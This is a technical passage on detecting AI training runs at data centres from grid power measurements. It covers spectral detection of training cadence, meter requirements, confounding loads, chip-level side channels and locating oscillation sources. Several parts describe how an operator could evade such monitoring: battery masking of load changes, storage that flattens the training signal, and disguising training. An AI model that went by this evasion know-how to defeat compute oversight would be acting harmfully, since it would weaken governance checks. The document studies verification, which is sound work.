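The only solution is that site A's load fell by 150 MW and the other data centre's load did not change. This assumes the model correctly represents the switch positions and which power plants adjusted their output. An unrecorded switch operation could change both flows without any change in load.

Data centre B shares a substation with site A, so its effect on the two lines would also be 0.6 and 0.4 MW, and the equations would give only the combined change at the two sites. Line flows can separate loads at different places on the network, including the sources of rapid fluctuations, but not loads behind the same connection. An outsider would also struggle to use the method, because American operators restrict access to detailed network models for security reasons.

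### On-site generation, batteries and curtailment

Even a perfect meter at site A's connection records only what site A takes from the grid. In each of these cases, the site's equipment would normally use 300 MW:

| What happens at site A | Power used by the site's equipment | Grid reading |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 300 MW | 300 MW |
| Its own turbines supply 120 MW | 300 MW | 180 MW |
| A battery charges at 50 MW | 300 MW | 350 MW |
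| The battery supplies 50 MW | 300 MW | 250 MW |
| The operator cuts computing and cooling by 100 MW | 200 MW | 200 MW |
| Backup generators take over 100 MW | 300 MW | 200 MW |

The last two rows could both result from the same demand-response agreement, under which a customer takes less power from the grid when demand is high. The utility gets the 100 MW reduction it paid for either way, but an observer who used the reading to measure computing would be right only in the first case.

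Albustami and colleagues study sudden drops in a facility's electricity use. They prove that, in a simplified model with steady conditions, a fall in computing and a switch to backup supply can produce exactly the same voltage and current where the facility connects to the grid. For example, if the current is 80% of the expected value, all the equipment may be connected to the grid and working at 80%, or only 80% of it may be connected and working fully.

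The reactive share of the current a site still draws can help distinguish a switch to backup power from a fall in computing. In detailed simulations, a complete switch to backup left a small current that was more than 99% reactive, probably because some filters stayed connected to the grid. After a fall in computing, the remaining current was 28 to 45% reactive. The reactive share was a much weaker clue when only part of the site disconnected. For those cases, Albustami and colleagues propose combining the meter data with readings of the computing load, which an outside observer wouldn't have.

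The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops reliability standards for the grid, has called for disturbance recorders at large computing sites. In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file standards for such loads by the end of the year. The recorders should help operators explain sudden drops, but alone they would not resolve the ambiguity that Albustami and colleagues describe.

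These cases appear differently in public data. EIA says its hourly figures include only power plants that a balancing authority manages or whose operations it can see. If site A ran entirely on private turbines that the authority couldn't see, its 300 MW would probably be missing from both generation and demand. EIA's instructions tell balancing authorities to exclude electricity for charging batteries from demand, but only when they know about the charging. A battery behind site A's meter might therefore count as ordinary demand while it charged and reduce reported demand while it supplied the site. The instructions also bar authorities from counting paid load reductions as generation, so a curtailment would appear as lower demand, with no reason given.

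An operator could also use a battery to hide activity. Hart pointed out in 1989 that a household could defeat the monitor by charging and discharging a storage device at random, though the strange pattern would itself attract attention. Site A's operator could hide a drop in power use less conspicuously with a 100 MW battery that held 400 MWh. If the site cut its power from 300 to 200 MW for four hours while the battery charged at 100 MW, the grid reading would stay at 300 MW.

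## Can training be told from other computing in the power signal?

Hourly power readings can't distinguish training from serving at site A, but readings taken several times a second may show the repeating rise and fall in power draw during a training run.

### The training cycle

Large training runs are usually synchronous, meaning all the chips work through each step, or iteration, together. Each chip first processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change, which takes a lot of power. The chips then exchange results, and they draw less power while they wait for data from one another. No chip can start the next iteration until the slowest has finished, so the chips' power use rises and falls together, and these swings add up across the site.

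Published figures for the fall in power differ widely. Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) models training with a drop of about 30%. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) shows a profile, based on a real-world recording, that alternates between 50% and 100% of the rated load. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on reducing these swings, large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would cause a 66.7 MW swing if they all fell from full power to idle.

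The training cadence is the number of iterations per second, in hertz (Hz). Kimpson and colleagues assume 0.5 to 1.5 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* considers iterations lasting one to ten seconds, or 0.1 to 1 Hz. According to *EasyRider*, power also drops less regularly, every few minutes, when a run saves its progress, restarts or stalls.

### From a rhythm to a spectral line

A power spectrum shows how strongly a signal varies at each frequency. A regular cycle appears in it as a narrow line at the cadence, with further lines at two, three and more times that frequency. For a load that switches between two levels, the formula that Krajacic and colleagues use is equivalent to:

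**amplitude of line n = (2 × swing ÷ nπ) × |sin(nπD)|**

The swing is the difference between the high and low power levels, D is the fraction of each cycle spent at the high level, and line n is at n times the cadence. Suppose site A draws 320 MW for 80% of each iteration and 220 MW for the rest, which averages 300 MW. At one iteration a second, the strongest line is at 1 Hz, with an amplitude of about 37 MW, and the next is at 2 Hz, with about 30 MW. Real iterations vary slightly in length, which spreads each line over a range of frequencies.

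Serving has no such common cycle. Requests arrive at different times and need different amounts of work, and the serving software adds and removes them at every step. Processing a long prompt causes a short burst of power, but these bursts come at irregular times, so the fluctuations spread over many frequencies.

They also partly cancel across a large site. Suppose site A has 10,000 groups of chips and the power of each group typically varies by 10 kW. If all the groups trained one model in step, their variations would add up to 100 MW. If they served users independently, the variations would combine as the square root of the number of groups:

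√10,000 × 10 kW = 1 MW

### Tracking a line that drifts

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a facility where one large job uses 90% of the AI computing power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs, which adjust existing models with extra data, use the other 10%. The large job is training in one set of simulations and serving in the other, and the detector has to tell the two sets apart.

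The training part of the simulation comes from Ko and Zhu, who based it on published measurements of chips and data centres. The simulation adds a slow drift in the cadence. Overheating chips or congested network links can slow a real run for anything from tens of seconds to hours, so its spectral line doesn't stay at one frequency.

The detector, a Viterbi tracker, uses a method that engineers developed for sonar and physicists later adopted to search for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each. The spectra cover 0.3 to 1.7 Hz in 23 steps of 0.0625 Hz. In each frame, the detector compares the power at every frequency with the frame's median. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

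**score = [sum of ln(power on the path ÷ median power) − number of frequency steps moved] ÷ number of frames**

A path gains points by staying on strong frequencies and loses one point for every frequency step it moves between frames. A training line that drifts slowly scores high because the path can follow it and lose few points. Random fluctuations might be strong at 0.625 Hz in one frame and 1.375 Hz in the next, but a path that followed them would lose 12 points on that move.

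The detector reports training if the score exceeds a threshold, which Kimpson and colleagues set so that 1% of the recordings without a large training run would exceed it. With this threshold, the detector found every training run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of them at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz. Two simpler tests look for a line at a fixed frequency. The better one found 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% at 0.4 Hz.

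The false-alarm rate is uncertain because each set contained only 200 recordings. A rate of 1% means two false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be two or three times higher. Even 1% is high for continuous monitoring, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows and a site that only served users would trigger about three false alarms a day.

Kimpson and colleagues reduce this problem by combining the windows. For each window they calculate p, roughly the share of windows without a large training run that score at least as high. They multiply the values of 1 ÷ (2√p) together and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window at the 1% threshold contributes a factor of 5, so five such windows in a row would raise the alarm after 25 minutes. An ordinary window, with p around 0.5, reduces the product. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this test raised three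 false alarms.

### How fast the meter must be

The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each one over no more than half a second. Kimpson and colleagues varied both settings:

| Readings per second | Averaging time | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | Nearly all |
| 2 | None | Nearly all |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |
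| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

A meter needs more than two readings per cycle to record a frequency correctly. With one reading a second, a cadence of 0.9 Hz appears as a variation at 0.1 Hz, outside the search band. Two readings a second can correctly record only cadences below 1 Hz. The detector still found faster ones because they appeared at false frequencies inside the band. Many meters filter these out, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

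Averaging removes the line in a different way. A one-second average of a 1 Hz cycle always includes one complete rise and fall, so the result never changes. With longer averages, part of a cycle may be left over at the end, but its effect is small:

**largest remaining fraction = 1 ÷ (π × frequency × averaging time)**

For a 0.9 Hz line averaged over an hour, this fraction is about one ten-thousandth. Site A's 37 MW line would change the hourly figure by less than 4 kW, and public US grid demand data are rounded to the nearest megawatt. A year of hourly data wouldn't reveal the line either. Hourly readings might show a training run starting or ending, if the site's average power changed, but they can't distinguish a steady run from steady serving.

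SCADA readings, taken every few seconds, are also too slow. Phasor measurement units are fast enough. They commonly report 30 or 60 times a second, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review that has not yet been peer-reviewed.

Even with a fast meter, a detector can miss a training run if its search band doesn't cover the right frequencies. Iterations longer than about 3.3 seconds put the main line below 0.3 Hz, the lower limit of this detector's band, although some of the higher lines would still fall inside it. This could matter for the largest runs, because *EasyRider* describes iterations that end every few seconds. Kimpson and colleagues note that an observer could extend the band downwards by using longer frames.

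### When training is only part of the load

The training run may be only a small part of the power an outside observer measures. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run's share of the AI power from 90% to 20%, and the detector still found every run. But the freed power went to the smaller training and fine-tuning runs, which also produce spectral lines, so the detector may have found one of those rather than the main run.

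In another test, unrelated computing made up half of the metered load. Three classifiers, which combine several features of the signal, still recognised the training in every recording. This is better evidence, but site A's neighbours account for two-thirds of the load at the shared substation, and the paper reports no test with that much unrelated load.

A rough calculation suggests that the line could survive. The neighbours' total power matters less than how much it fluctuates at nearby frequencies. A steady 600 MW adds nothing between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. Suppose the neighbours' power also fluctuates randomly by 50 MW (root mean square, a standard measure of typical size), spread evenly from 0.1 to 4 Hz. Each step of 0.0625 Hz then contains 1.6% of the variance:

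50 MW × √0.016 ≈ 6 MW

Site A's 37 MW line has a root mean square of 26 MW. If blurring leaves half of the line's power in the strongest frequency step, the root mean square there is about 19 MW, three times the neighbours' contribution, so the line would stand out. This calculation assumes that no neighbour has a regular rhythm. If data centre B were also training a model, the meter would record both lines, and the observer would still have to work out which site produced which.

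An observer might also look for the effect of training on the grid's frequency. In Ko and Zhu's simulations, the strongest grid oscillation was usually around 1 Hz. As large training runs made up a smaller share of the AI load, a component at 1.8 Hz, just above the detector's search band, became stronger than the one at 1 Hz.

### Machines with the same rhythm

To test how easily other machines could be mistaken for training, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training a model. Each of the three classifiers labelled every one of them as training in at least 97% of recordings:

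- A program that carries out every training calculation but discards the result.
- A program that calculates changes to a model without applying them.
- A repetitive calculation unrelated to AI.
- A power controller that keeps switching between two levels.
- A serving system whose requests arrive in regular waves.

The same classifiers had separated training from ordinary serving perfectly, so adding more features didn't help with these cases. A faster or more precise meter wouldn't help either if the loads draw power in the same pattern. Combining many windows doesn't help because a machine that imitates training does so in every window, and each window adds misleading evidence that it is training.

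Serving that draws power in a regular cycle is probably the most worrying case at a real data centre, because it is ordinary AI work that could be mistaken for training. A company that tests a model on a large set of stored questions can process them in equal batches, and servers that only read prompts can settle into a similar cycle.

A chip's own power management can also produce a line in the power spectrum. Kimpson and colleagues measured one between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. It appeared whenever the load varied. They expect it to matter less at a large site, because the combined signal from independent controllers grows only as the square root of their number, while the signal from synchronised training grows in proportion to the number of chips.

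At a shared substation, loads other than computing may also look like training. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) cites a May 2026 alert in which NERC names AI training and electric arc furnaces, which melt steel, as the loads most likely to force oscillations onto the grid. If the power draw of mill C's furnaces fluctuated at a steady rate near 1 Hz, an observer could mistake it for a training run.

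Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of each facility's known non-training spectral lines and ignoring signals that match it, as gravitational-wave researchers do for lines produced by their instruments. An inspector with access to the facility's hardware could compile this list. An outside observer would have to build it from readings taken when the site was known not to be training, and would also need to build one for the neighbours.

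### How much real evidence is there?

The 96% detection rate comes entirely from synthetic recordings. Ko and Zhu took their training model's parameters from published measurements, and its output broadly resembles public power traces. But they couldn't check it quantitatively, because companies keep facility-scale measurements private.

The serving model is weaker because Kimpson and colleagues designed it themselves and have not compared it with measurements. It treats all serving as a single system, which leaves out the cancellation between independent groups of chips and makes the test harder than reality. But the simulated serving also has no regular rhythm, which makes the test easier. The false-alarm rate could therefore be much higher at a real site if its serving work were even partly periodic.

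The best evidence from a real grid is a year-long record from the utility Dominion's phasor measurement units. According to Cheerla, it showed a data centre load rising and falling at about 0.40 Hz, which engineers had first taken for a grid stability problem. The record shows that a regular data centre cycle can be visible from the grid, and 0.40 Hz lies within the detector's search band.

The cycle may not have come from training. Cheerla discusses it alongside synchronised training but doesn't report any confirmation from the operator. The A100's power-management component is another possible source because its range includes the cycle's frequency, though it should be weak at the scale of a whole facility. To settle such a case, a researcher would need the operator's record of what the chips were doing.

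### Evidence from a single chip

Measurements close to a chip contain much more detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

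Much of the evidence came from the optimiser update, the step in each iteration that changes the model's weights. Memory speed limits this step more than calculation speed does, so the chip draws less power, in a distinctive pattern. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, so classification was easier than it would be with five-second samples from a run that updates less often.

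The 97% figure can't be applied to a facility meter. The probe doesn't respond to frequencies below 34 Hz, so it can't directly record a cadence of about 1 Hz, and the classifier relies on faster variations, mostly below 20,000 Hz. The facility's electrical equipment removes most of these before they reach an outside meter. Cheerla notes that a chip can change its power within microseconds, but its power supply slows changes at the facility level to about 50 milliseconds. A 20,000 Hz variation completes 1,000 cycles in that time.

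Adding up the power draw of thousands of chips also blurs the detail, because their fastest variations don't line up to the microsecond, even though the chips may all start an iteration together. A facility meter takes readings much less often, too. Kimpson and colleagues expect around ten a second, a millionth of the rate in the chip experiment.

The training cadence is easier to measure at a facility than at a single chip because power drops deeply when many chips wait together for each other's results. A chip training alone doesn't have to wait for others, and on the A100 the cadence changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts.

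In a second chip-level experiment, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of an H200 GPU while it was idle or serving a model, then built a check that flags anything unlike those recordings. Although the check was built without any examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

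This check depends on a complete set of reference recordings. When Kimpson built it from recordings of only one kind of serving, its alarm stayed on almost the whole time the chip was idle. An inspector might obtain the recordings by visiting the site, but an outside observer has no verified examples of site A's permitted work. To that observer, anything unusual could be training, a new serving system or a neighbour's machine.

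In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that it would probably be difficult to classify chip activity from power use if the operator did not cooperate, but perhaps feasible with temporary access to the operator's code. The single-chip results are more encouraging for cases where inspectors can place a probe beside the hardware. Operators may also try to disguise training. In Kimpson and colleagues' tests, most attempts to do so failed, and the most effective ones made training much more expensive.

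### Smoothing for the grid

Data centre operators have a reason to reduce the regular rise and fall in a training run's power even if they have nothing to hide. An electricity grid has natural frequencies, some between 0.1 and 1 Hz, at which its generators tend to swing against one another. If a training run's power rises and falls at one of these frequencies, it can build up a much larger oscillation in the grid. Krajacic and colleagues warn that this can cause flickering lights, disconnected equipment and blackouts.

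Some utilities now limit the swings. Southern Company, which supplies electricity in the south-eastern United States, caps the variation in a facility's power at 10 MW in each 0.1 Hz band between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla. If the cap refers to the amplitude of a line, site A would have to reduce its 37 MW line by almost three-quarters.

Energy storage can do this by supplying power during the high phase of each iteration and recharging during the low phase. In the example, site A's high level is 20 MW above its average for 0.8 seconds. A store that removed the whole swing would need to supply:

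20 MW × 0.8 s = 16 megajoules, or about 4.4 kWh

That's a small amount of energy for a 300 MW site. It is harder to recharge at 80 MW during the remaining 0.2 seconds, then repeat the cycle every second for weeks. Kimpson and colleagues point to the cost of the power electronics, wear on the storage and energy lost in each cycle.

Partial smoothing has less effect at the facility's own meter than the reduction in megawatts suggests. If the equipment weakens all fluctuations near 1 Hz by about the same proportion, the line still stands out from the site's other variations until the meter's noise hides it. Equipment that suppresses only a narrow range of frequencies interferes more with detection. In the simulations, halving the signal in such a range had almost no effect on detection, but removing 90–100% of it around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz cut detection to between 45% and 63%.

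Smoothing at site A doesn't reduce the neighbours' fluctuations at a shared substation. If smoothing cut site A's line to 10 MW, its strongest frequency step would contain only about 5 MW, under the same assumptions as before. The neighbours would contribute 6 MW to that step, so a line that had been easy to see could become indistinguishable from the background.

A store that flattened the load completely would erase the line from any meter outside it. A meter between the store and the chips would still record the training cycle, as would a meter on the store itself, but an outside observer is unlikely to have either. It isn't clear how often real sites flatten their load almost completely because, according to Cheerla, researchers have mostly tested smoothing on facility models not checked against measurements. An observer who finds no line at site A therefore can't conclude that the site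 isn't training.

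## How is a power fluctuation traced to one facility among several?

An observer can detect the regular power fluctuation of a training run in a reading that covers several sites without knowing which site produced it. A sensor on each site's own line helps, but isn't enough to identify the source, because one site's fluctuation also appears in its neighbours' readings.

### How a fluctuation spreads

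When site A's load rises, more current flows through the lines and transformers it shares with its neighbours, and the voltage at the substation dips slightly. An electric heater's power is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so it falls too. Suppose the voltage dips by 0.5% in each training cycle, and half of town D's 200 MW goes to heaters and similar equipment. The town's power then falls by about 1 MW each time. Data centre B's power supplies hold their power constant, so they draw about 0.5% more current. Sensors on the lines to both town D and data centre B would therefore record changes that repeat with site A's training cycle.

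Grid frequency carries the fluctuation across the whole grid, because generators everywhere slow down slightly when load rises and speed up when it falls. If the fluctuation repeats at a rate close to one of the grid's natural frequencies, distant generators can swing more than equipment near the source, so the largest swing doesn't reliably indicate where the source is. *Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) cites an event in January 2019 in which a single source disturbed the entire Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of the eastern United States.

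Engineers call a power fluctuation a forced oscillation when a persistent outside disturbance keeps it going. They widely regard finding and disconnecting the source as the best remedy, according to *Feasibility of Pareto-Improving Damping Control of Forced Oscillations* (2026), so they have developed many methods to locate it.

### What a second sensor adds

Sun (2026), in *Identifiability Limits of Forced Oscillation Sources in Power Systems*, works out when grid data can single out a source at all. Each possible source produces its own pattern of readings across the sensors. The observer can calculate these patterns from a model of the grid but doesn't know how large the fluctuation is, so only the ratios between readings are useful. Suppose a fluctuation of one unit would produce these readings:

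| Source of the fluctuation | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Site A | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| A data centre at another substation | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the sensors record 2.0 and 0.8, their ratio matches a fluctuation at site A. Sensor 1's reading alone could come from two units at site A or four at the other data centre. Sun proves that one steady reading at one frequency can never distinguish between such possibilities, though the start or end of a fluctuation may contain more information.

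Data centre B shares a substation with site A. If B's pattern were also 1.0 and 0.4, more precise sensors at the same places wouldn't distinguish the two. If B's pattern were 1.0 and 0.42, the sites could be distinguished in principle, but Sun's guarantee of a correct answer would hold only if all errors stayed below about 0.9% of the signal. Sensors are therefore most useful where the candidates' patterns differ most, which may not be where the swing is largest.

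Sun's proof covers one source of constant strength and frequency. It doesn't cover two training runs at once or a cadence that drifts.

### Following the energy

The most widely used method of locating a source calculates the direction in which the oscillation's energy flows. It is called the dissipating energy flow method, and it adds up two products over time:

**energy along a line = sum of (2π × power deviation × frequency deviation) + sum of (reactive power deviation × relative voltage change)**

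Each deviation is a reading minus its average. If the power leaving a facility tends to be above average when the local frequency is too, the first term is positive and energy is flowing out. A source sends energy out, and other equipment absorbs it.

Suppose every line at the shared substation has a phasor measurement unit, and the measurements show 10 units of energy flowing out of site A, 1 into data centre B, 1 into the mill, 2 into the town and 6 into the wider grid. The flows balance, and site A is clearly the source. With a sensor only on the line to the wider grid, the observer would see 6 units leaving the substation and would know only that the source was one of the four loads.

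The method has a good record on real events. *Using Effective Generator Impedance for Forced Oscillation Source Location* (2017) counts more than 50 events in New England and the western United States in which the method found the source. *Using Passivity Theory to Interpret the Dissipating Energy Flow Method* (2018) reports successful use on hundreds of events in New England alone. But Sun notes that the successes came mainly from events dominated by power plants, so they are weaker evidence that the method works for data centres.

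The method is known to make ordinary loads look like sources, which matters for site A because town D could look like one too. The theory behind the method assumes power lines without losses and loads whose power doesn't change with voltage. Real lines and heaters have resistance, which *Using Passivity Theory* shows can make a load look like a source. In 17 oscillations between about 0.2 and 0.6 Hz, an area of ordinary load near Boston appeared to send out energy.

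The energy method can also fail when sensors are missing. *An Online Data-Driven Method to Locate Forced Oscillation Sources from Power Plants* (2022) simulated an oscillation with no sensor at the generator that caused it, and the method found no source. In a real Danish event, the method pointed to two locations that the investigation had ruled out, according to *Data-Driven Post-Event Analysis with Real-World Oscillation Data from Denmark* (2025). The Danish grid operator instead used the timing of reactive power and voltage, along with practical knowledge such as which new plants were being tested.

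*Locating Power System Oscillation Sources by Extracting Interharmonics from Synchrophasor Data* (Xu and Xu, 2026) proposes an alternative based on the current's waveform. A 60 Hz current that grows and shrinks once a second mathematically equals a steady 60 Hz current plus weaker currents at 59 and 61 Hz. Something must supply the power at those extra frequencies, so a load that sends out power at 59 or 61 Hz is a source of the oscillation, even though it normally takes in power at 60 Hz. Xu and Xu found that phasor data are adequate for oscillations up to about 20 Hz, which easily includes training cadences. However, their detailed examples are a wind farm and a solar farm, and the method needs a sensor at each facility's point of interconnection.

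### Two oscillations on Dominion's grid

In the summer of 2022, staff at three substations on Dominion's grid noticed flickering lights. The voltage oscillated at 14.7 Hz for about two hours. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) describe how they traced the cause in *Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center*.

Investigators compared the strength and timing of the oscillation on the surrounding lines. The oscillation was mainly in reactive power, where Sun warns that the energy method can fail. It flowed outwards from two substations that supplied data centres. A third data centre substation, between them, had no sensor, but almost as much of the oscillation entered it as left it, so it was unlikely to be the source. The investigators also ruled out two nearby solar plants, which couldn't regulate voltage at night.

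The data centre's owner confirmed that the oscillation came from the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), the battery-backed units that keep servers running through a power cut. The researchers had located the source correctly, but the oscillation was unrelated to training.

The same sensors recorded a brief voltage sag exactly once a second, and the sags deepened for about ten seconds in every minute. They produced spectral lines at 1 Hz and its multiples, much as a training run would. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues suggest that a data centre's regular cycle could explain the deeper sags, but they didn't confirm this. The exact timing looks more like clock-controlled equipment than training, whose cadence tends to drift.

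Dominion's 0.40 Hz cycle, which engineers first took for a stability problem, is closer to the rhythm an observer of site A would look for. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini et al., 2026) reports that a line failure in July 2025 left one line supplying the area, and the power on it began to swing by 10 to 15 MW. The swings were strongest at one of the two supply points of a 100 MW data centre. They were almost as strong on the line feeding the area, so their size couldn't show whether the data centre caused them or was responding to them. The timing of power and voltage showed that the data centre was the cause.

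A full day of readings then showed that the data centre had produced the same cycle before the line failed. The failure had only concentrated the swings on one line. Readings from the supply point let the researchers distinguish a change in the load from a change in the surrounding grid.

The cycle's frequency also changed over the year. It was about 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and most often 0.2 Hz afterwards, while the 0.4 Hz version appeared only after almost a year of operation. An observer who recorded a neighbour's cycle in one month might therefore not recognise it in another. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues don't report what the computers were doing in any of these periods.

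### Facilities that rise and fall together

Several facilities may also fluctuate together because they share one training run. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, look for this in one-second power readings from several substations. Their method has four steps:

1. Subtract each substation's average over the past 30 seconds, which removes slow trends.
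2. Divide the result by that substation's usual variation, so that large and small sites count equally.
3. Use the latest 30 readings to calculate how strongly each pair of substations varies together.
4. Find the patterns of joint movement that account for the variation.

The last step uses eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a pattern of movement across the substations, and its eigenvalue is the amount of variation that follows the pattern. The result is a single number:

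**Synchronization Index = largest eigenvalue ÷ sum of all eigenvalues**

If N substations vary equally and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the index equals (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N. For three substations with a correlation of 0.6:

(1 + 2 × 0.6) ÷ 3 = 2.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.73

The strongest pattern then accounts for 73% of the variation. The index would be 0.33 if the three were unrelated and 1 if they were perfectly correlated.

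The eigenvector for the strongest pattern shows how much each substation takes part in it. Its squared entries add up to 1, so each entry squared is one substation's share of the pattern. In this example, each substation's share is a third. In one of Chaudhary and colleagues' simulated episodes, the shares were 73%, 15% and 12%.

The index can be high even when the sites aren't synchronised. The second step uses each site's variation in an earlier baseline period, so a site whose power starts to vary much more than usual can dominate the total. If the swings at one substation tripled while those at the other two stayed the same, and none were correlated, the variances would be 9, 1 and 1, and the index would be 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82. The eigenvector would give that substation the whole share, showing that it alone caused the high index, so an operator needs to read both results.

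The method also needs a separate reading for each facility. Site A and data centre B have only one combined reading at the shared substation, so the method couldn't distinguish between them.

### How well did the index work?

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with three AI data centres of 200 to 250 MW. They split the 800-second simulation into 770 overlapping windows and labelled 102 of them as synchronised. The index ranked a synchronised window above a normal one 85% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

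The alarm performed much less well. It adds up how far the index exceeds a set level and sounds when the total passes a threshold. It went off in 52% of the synchronised windows and 20.8% of the normal ones. This produced about 53 correct alarms and 139 false ones, so only about 28% of the flagged windows were synchronised. The alarm caught five of the 13 separate episodes, and the eight it missed all lasted eight seconds or less.

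Even these results may overstate how well the index works. Chaudhary and colleagues labelled a window as synchronised if any pair of substations had a correlation above 0.6, and they calculated the index from the same table of correlations. The test therefore mainly shows that two summaries of the same numbers agree, not how often the index detects a shared training run.

The reported average delay of 1.8 seconds is also hard to interpret. Even at 0.773, the highest index in any episode, the total would take about five seconds to climb from zero to the threshold, so it must often have been rising before the labelled episode began.

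Under ordinary conditions, with no shared training, the simulation produced an index of about 0.52, well above 0.33. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute this to a 20-second cooling cycle they added to all three sites. If all pairs of sites were equally correlated, an index of 0.52 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.27.

### Do the episodes last long enough?

One reading per second is too slow to follow a training cycle that repeats every second. Simultaneous readings could still show that power use at two sites was high or low together, but ordinary SCADA systems often read different substations at slightly different times. For a 1 Hz cycle, a half-second delay between readings would make two sites that rise and fall together look exactly opposed.

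The method therefore depends on slower episodes. Chaudhary and colleagues say that each episode lasts as long as the chips take to exchange results, typically 10 to 30 seconds. Their only source for that figure is their own earlier paper, *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, which considers whole iterations of one to ten seconds, and an exchange can't last longer than the iteration that contains it. Chatterjee (2026), an engineer at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, also puts the cycle at 0.1 to 1 Hz, or one cycle every one to ten seconds.

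The simulation doesn't support the assumption either. Its iterations are about 3.3 seconds apart, and the labelled episodes had a median length of five seconds.

Accounts also differ on whether power rises or falls while the chips exchange results. Chaudhary and colleagues describe a brief spike, but Chatterjee describes a low-power phase, and most models of training also treat it as one. The index would respond as readily to a shared dip as to a shared spike, so the disagreement affects the explanation more than the calculation.

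Slower shared changes probably occur. If a run pauses to save its progress or restarts after a fault, power could drop at several sites for much longer than one iteration. But these events come minutes apart, and Chaudhary and colleagues didn't test the method on them.

### A faster detector

In August 2026 the same team described a detector that takes 20 readings a second from each of three facilities. It calculates the correlation between each pair, and a small neural network then classifies the sites as independent or correlated. The network runs on a cheap computer that a utility could install in a substation.

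| | Synchronization Index | Edge-device detector |
|---|---|---|
| Readings per second | 1 | 20 |
| Observation window | 30 s | 3.2 to 60 s |
| Needs labelled examples | No | Yes |
| Output | Degree of synchronisation and each substation's share | Independent or correlated |
| Chance of ranking a synchronised window higher | 85% | 84% with a 60 s window |

The two scores in the last row are similar, but the edge-device detector was tested more fairly. Its labels came from the simulation settings that determined whether the sites were linked, and Chaudhary and colleagues tested it on simulated runs that weren't in its training data. A second network, trained on the raw power readings, was 74.5% accurate on familiar runs but no better than chance on new ones. Correlations carried over to new runs because they don't depend on the exact shape of the power signal.

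With a 60-second window, the detector was right only 77% of the time, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. With a 3.2-second window, it was hardly better than that 67% baseline.

Longer observation should help. Chaudhary and colleagues derive a formula for the ranking score, in which Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and T is the window in seconds:

**score = Φ(0.14 × √T)**

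The formula predicts that a score of 95% would take about 138 seconds. But it also predicts 60% at 3.2 seconds and 86% at 60 seconds, while the measured scores were 71% and 84%. The measured score rose more slowly than predicted, so reaching 95% would probably take longer than 138 seconds.

The simulation updated each site's load only twice a second, which leaves out most of the fluctuations between 0.2 and 3 Hz, so the faster readings don't show that the detector recognises the training cadence. Chaudhary and colleagues also placed the sensors at the facilities and haven't tested the detector on a real event involving several sites.

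### One job or a shared cause?

Power use at two data centres can rise and fall together because they share a training run or because both respond to the same weather, electricity price or voltage disturbance. Correlation alone doesn't show which cause is responsible.

Unrelated training runs at two sites are fairly easy to rule out. If one site's power fluctuated at 0.8 Hz and the other's at 0.9 Hz, the two would move in and out of step every ten seconds, and their correlation over a minute would be close to zero. If both frequencies drifted in the same way for hours, a common cause would be very likely.

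To check for an outside cause, the observer can add a substation that has no data centre and remove its influence:

**remaining correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) ÷ √[(1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)]**

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two data centres, and the other two are each data centre's correlation with the comparison substation. If r₁₂ is 0.5 and the others are both 0.7, the remaining correlation is only 0.02, and an outside cause explains nearly all of the original correlation. The correction fails if the training run itself moves the voltage at the comparison substation, because it then also removes the correlation that the training run caused.

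A fault at one site can be a better test of whether facilities share a computing job. Albustami and colleagues report that NERC warns a disturbance at one facility could reduce demand at others that share its computing work. If a distant data centre with normal voltage lost load in the same second as a site hit by a local fault, a shared job would be a plausible explanation.

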